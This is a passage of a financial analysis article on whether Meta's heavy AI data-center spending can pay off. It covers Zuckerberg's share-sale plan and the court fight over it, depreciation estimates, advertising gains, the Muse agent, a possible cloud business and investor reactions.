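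Under the final terms, Zuckerberg can immediately sell a fifth of his Class C shares, which make up about a tenth of his stake in Meta and are worth some $23.8 billion. He can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares. In return, he agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. Meta would get none of the money from his sales. If he sold soon after January, he would compete for buyers with the company, which wants to sell up to $60 billion of the same stock.

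Opposition from two pension funds would not normally stop a controlled company, but Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears such disputes, may do so.

The funds, which belong to the trade union branch Steamfitters Local 449, sued Zuckerberg and the rest of the board on 27 October together with two individual investors. The plaintiffs say he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California, and that its three members were not independent of him. Meta responds that the board approved the plan unanimously, on the recommendation of independent directors.

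The court first scheduled an early January hearing on whether to halt the plan and refused Meta's request for a full trial before the 19th, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta then agreed to issue no Class C shares until a trial in April, according to *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. By then the case combined ten lawsuits.

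Meta had expected to start selling Class C stock in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) noted that the company had not yet agreed on terms for the program. The delay is therefore short. Losing the case would matter more, and Meta could lose. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that the same court had blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which is seeking a review of the decision. If the court also rules against Meta, the company could borrow more or find more partners like Blue Owl. It could also sell voting shares, but only if Zuckerberg accepted a smaller majority.

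## Can the spending pay off without a cloud business?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also spend heavily on data centers, but they rent much of the capacity to other companies, often under contracts that last for years. This means they know part of their income before the machines are running, and a customer who orders too much still has to pay. Meta has to earn back its spending by selling more advertising, or by selling AI products that barely existed a year ago. Briefly's *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors*, an extract from press coverage of the October 2025 earnings call, noted that Zuckerberg wasn't worried about building too much, even though Meta had no cloud business like Microsoft's or Google's.

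Contracts protect the cloud companies less than they seem to, because some of their largest customers are AI labs that lose money and may not be able to pay for everything they have ordered. Still, if demand for AI falls short, those customers will absorb some of the cloud companies' losses, while Meta would bear most of its own.

### What a year of equipment has to earn

Suppose Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its forecast, and writes all of it off evenly over 5.5 years, the useful life it adopted in 2025 for most of its servers. That would cost about $25 billion a year, a tenth of the roughly $256 billion in revenue it expects for 2026. To break even on the equipment bought that year, Meta would need about 10% more revenue than it would have had without the equipment, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and the cost of capital.

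Buildings last much longer than servers, which lowers the annual cost. If a third of the money went into buildings that last 25 years, that cost would be about $19 billion. But if the chips were worth using for only four years, it would be back at $25 billion.

The bigger difficulty is that Meta plans to keep spending. In the simple version of the example, each further year at $140 billion adds $25 billion to annual depreciation, until it levels off at $140 billion in about 2031. If revenue grew 15% a year until then, it would reach about $515 billion, and depreciation would take 27% of it, up from about 11% in the second quarter of 2026. With 25% growth the share would be 18%, which Meta could manage, but growing that fast for five more years would be hard for a company this large.

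### Zuckerberg's case for building early

On the Access podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly. On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, he said the company's feeds and advertising could use spare machines because they were running in a "compute-starved state". He added that Meta could also sell capacity to outsiders, who were asking for it almost every week.

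Advertising can use more computing power, but not simply by running bigger models. Li said on the same call that Meta's largest ad models cost too much to run every time it shows an ad, so Meta trains them and then transfers what they have learned to smaller models, which choose the ads. Meta was also testing a version of the smaller models that needs more computing power, which raised conversions on Instagram (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by a little over 2%. Gains like this are valuable because 1% of Meta's annual revenue is about $2.6 billion, but it would take ten lasting gains of that amount to pay for one year's equipment. Zuckerberg said that whenever Meta had built what it thought was an aggressive amount of computing power, it had found profitable uses for more. Meta was spending at most half as much in those years.

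Selling spare capacity would work well if Meta were the only company that had overbuilt. If its models failed while its rivals' succeeded, the rivals would need more computing power, and Meta could rent its machines to them at a good price. But if demand for AI fell short everywhere, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have spare capacity at the same time and rents would fall, so selling would do little to help Meta.

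Zuckerberg's last resort, slowing construction, saves money on new sites but doesn't stop the existing chips from aging. If $100 billion worth of chips sat idle for two years of a 5.5-year life, Meta would lose about $36 billion, even if demand then arrived in full. His worst case assumes that demand will eventually arrive.

Meta could limit its losses from idle machines by buying chips late, and Li said on its July 2026 call that it planned to do this for 2028 and beyond. But she also said Meta was trying to maximize its capacity in 2026 and 2027, so the plan doesn't apply to most of its current spending.

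Zuckerberg's argument also depends on how much Meta would lose by being late. He told analysts in October 2025 that the company with the best version of each AI capability would get a large part of that capability's value, so Meta could lose a lot by coming second. Yet Meta's experience suggests that it can tolerate some delay. Millions of people had already set up its new personal agent by the time it released its first frontier model in October 2026. Li said in July that Meta's reach should let it offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", which is reassuring about Meta's prospects but weakens the case for hurrying.

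### What advertising has earned so far

Advertising gives the best evidence that AI spending is paying off. Xinhua reported that Meta's ad revenue rose from $50.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $63.1 billion a year later. Over that year, Meta showed 10% more ads and the average price per ad rose 14%, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the October 2026 earnings call.

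Better AI could explain a good part of the price increase. Advertisers pay Meta for results, so each ad is worth more when the system shows it to someone likely to buy. On the July call, Li said that new models of users' interests, combined with Meta's large ad-ranking model, had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. Other gains were much smaller; for example, an early trial of large language models to understand users' preferences raised one type of conversion on Instagram by 1%. Li also attributed part of the second-quarter price increase to the economy and exchange rates.

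Meta measured all these gains itself, and it doesn't say how much computing power each one took. In October 2025, Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Li what test results made her confident of a return on "all this CapEx". She replied that conversions were growing faster than the number of ads shown, but gave no rate of return.

Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as a year earlier, although quarterly capex had risen 80%. The dollar increase was larger, at about $13.4 billion compared with $10.6 billion the year before. Advertising was growing just as fast before most of the new equipment existed. But much of that equipment had barely been used, so these figures don't show whether it will pay for itself.

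It is also unclear which spending deserves credit for the gains. The computing needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs were growing fastest, but most of the measured gains came from recommendation and ad systems that Meta would have improved anyway. The lab's work is starting to overlap with those systems. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta began using its Muse models to classify and summarize videos, and in October Zuckerberg said it was testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the recommendation and ad systems on its own. If that works, there will be a stronger case for crediting some of the advertising revenue to the lab.

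So far, advertising has kept Meta's underlying profit growing. In January 2026, Meta predicted that its operating income for the year would exceed 2025's, which was about $83 billion. Its October forecasts of revenue and expenses imply $76–83 billion, so it will probably miss, but only because of the $9.9 billion settlement with the states. The range would otherwise be $86–93 billion. However, most of the depreciation from the AI spending is still to come, so these figures understate its eventual effect on profit.

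### What Muse would have to earn

Meta's main attempt at a new source of revenue is Muse, a personal agent it launched in the United States and Canada in September 2026. According to Eastmoney's translation, more than 10 million people set it up in the first month and a half, and about 25% of them use it on any given day. More than a quarter of users have tried shopping with it, and their orders average over $200. Most people will use Muse for free. Meta plans to take a commission from merchants and sell subscriptions to people and businesses that need more computing power.

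*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) also reported that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. In the United States, the apps earn hundreds of dollars per user each year. At $300 per user, Muse would need about 85 million users to bring in $25 billion a year, the cost of one year's equipment in the earlier example. Meta has often attracted that many users to a new product.

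Earning $300 from each of them is harder. If 2.5 million of the current users each placed one $200 order a month and merchants paid Meta 3%, both of which are guesses, the orders would total $6 billion a year. Meta would receive $180 million, or $18 for each of the 10 million people who have set up Muse. Some of that could replace ad revenue Meta already earns, because a person who sends an agent to shop may see and click fewer ads.

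Muse also uses so much computing power that Meta hasn't yet launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year and highly profitable within several years. He is planning for more than a billion users, about 100 times as many as now. Even with a tenfold gain in efficiency, serving that many would take about ten times the computing power Muse uses today. With the same gain, Meta could serve 100 million users on the machines Muse already uses. The case for building computing power before Muse needs it therefore depends on Muse reaching a billion users soon.

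Meta's apps brought in only $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising in the third quarter, mostly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. According to Eastmoney's summary of the earnings call, AI products may start to add revenue in 2027 but will take longer to reach a large scale. Meta's earlier investment in virtual reality and smart glasses is a reason to be careful with such forecasts. Reality Labs, the unit that makes them, had $443 million in revenue in the quarter, and Meta still expects it to lose about $15 billion next year.

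### Is Meta becoming a cloud company?

Meta has moved toward selling computing power but doesn't appear to have started. When Zuckerberg raised the idea in October 2025, he said, "we haven't done that yet". On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that this would put Meta in competition with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Eight days later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the plan, according to *Zuckerberg: an AI cloud business for Meta 'makes sense'* (Dina, 2026).

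On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg said outsiders were offering to rent Meta's machines at "a significant premium over what we paid". An analyst asked why, in that case, Meta was renting machines from other companies. Zuckerberg replied that demand for computing power far exceeded supply, and that it would be "foolish" to sell all of Meta's for a short-term profit. He expected much higher margins from selling "intelligence", meaning the use of AI models, than from selling the computing power that runs them.

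The offers suggest that Meta hasn't overpaid so far. But if an outsider would pay a premium for a machine, Meta should keep it only for work that will eventually earn more than that. Zuckerberg believes Meta's products will earn more, though he has given no figures. The offers were also made during a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what others would pay for the machines if Meta no longer needed them.

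Meta has sold developers access to its models since July, and in October Zuckerberg described a new enterprise platform that would offer the models, a coding tool called Muse Code and other services. He reasoned that training a model is a large fixed cost, so Meta should spread it over as much high-margin use as possible. The platform brings Meta closer to the cloud companies' business, but without the long rental contracts that make their income more predictable.

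### How investors have reacted

Investors have sometimes punished Meta for higher spending and sometimes overlooked it. On 30 October 2025, the day after Meta warned of much higher capital spending in 2026, its shares fell 11%. Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) attributed the fall to fears that the spending wouldn't pay off. Meta had also reported a $15.9 billion tax charge, which cut its quarterly earnings from $7.25 to $1.05 a share. The charge was probably a minor cause of the fall, because it used no cash and the change in tax law behind it was lowering Meta's tax payments.

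In January 2026 Meta forecast that its capital spending would increase by well over half, but its shares rose about 10% because its revenue forecast was far better than analysts had expected. By the end of June the shares were down nearly 15% for the year, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026), and were doing worse than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

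A report on 1 July that Meta was planning a cloud business lifted its shares by more than 10% during the day. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power and have Meta as a key customer, fell 10.8% and 12.4%. At the October price of $625 a share, a tenth of Meta's value is about $160 billion, more than it will spend on capex in 2026. That is a very large reaction to a plan still in development, which Meta could yet change. Investors were probably more relieved to hear of another use for the machines than impressed by the profits the business might earn.

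The reaction to the October 2026 results is harder to interpret. That evening the shares rose by more than 5%, which Gerut attributed to revenue growth and early interest in Meta's AI tools. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported a gain of as much as 7%, and Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reported that they were still up the next morning in Europe. But shortly before US trading opened, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reported a 3% fall and blamed the spending forecast. Meta had raised only the bottom of that forecast, by $5 billion, and investors knew this when they bought the evening before. They also had a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico and the plan for non-voting stock to consider, so the fall can't be firmly attributed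 to AI spending.

Analysts' views have been more consistent than the share price. Nowak called Meta's planned improvements to advertising "very exciting" in October 2025. In July 2026 he saw "a lot of opportunities" in its new products but asked which would first show investors a measurable return. Zuckerberg said he expected meaningful growth in all of them and didn't pick one. Nowak's employer, Morgan Stanley, helped sell Meta's stock three months later, which is a reason to give his praise less weight than his question. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders.

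Another analyst, Justin Post of Bank of America, had asked in October 2025 whether AI products would be as profitable as Meta's earlier ones. Zuckerberg said it was too early to know, and that he wanted to maximize "profitability, not margin". That was a reasonable goal while Meta paid for its data centers with its own cash. Now that it is selling stock, shareholders also have to ask whether profit will grow faster than the number of shares.
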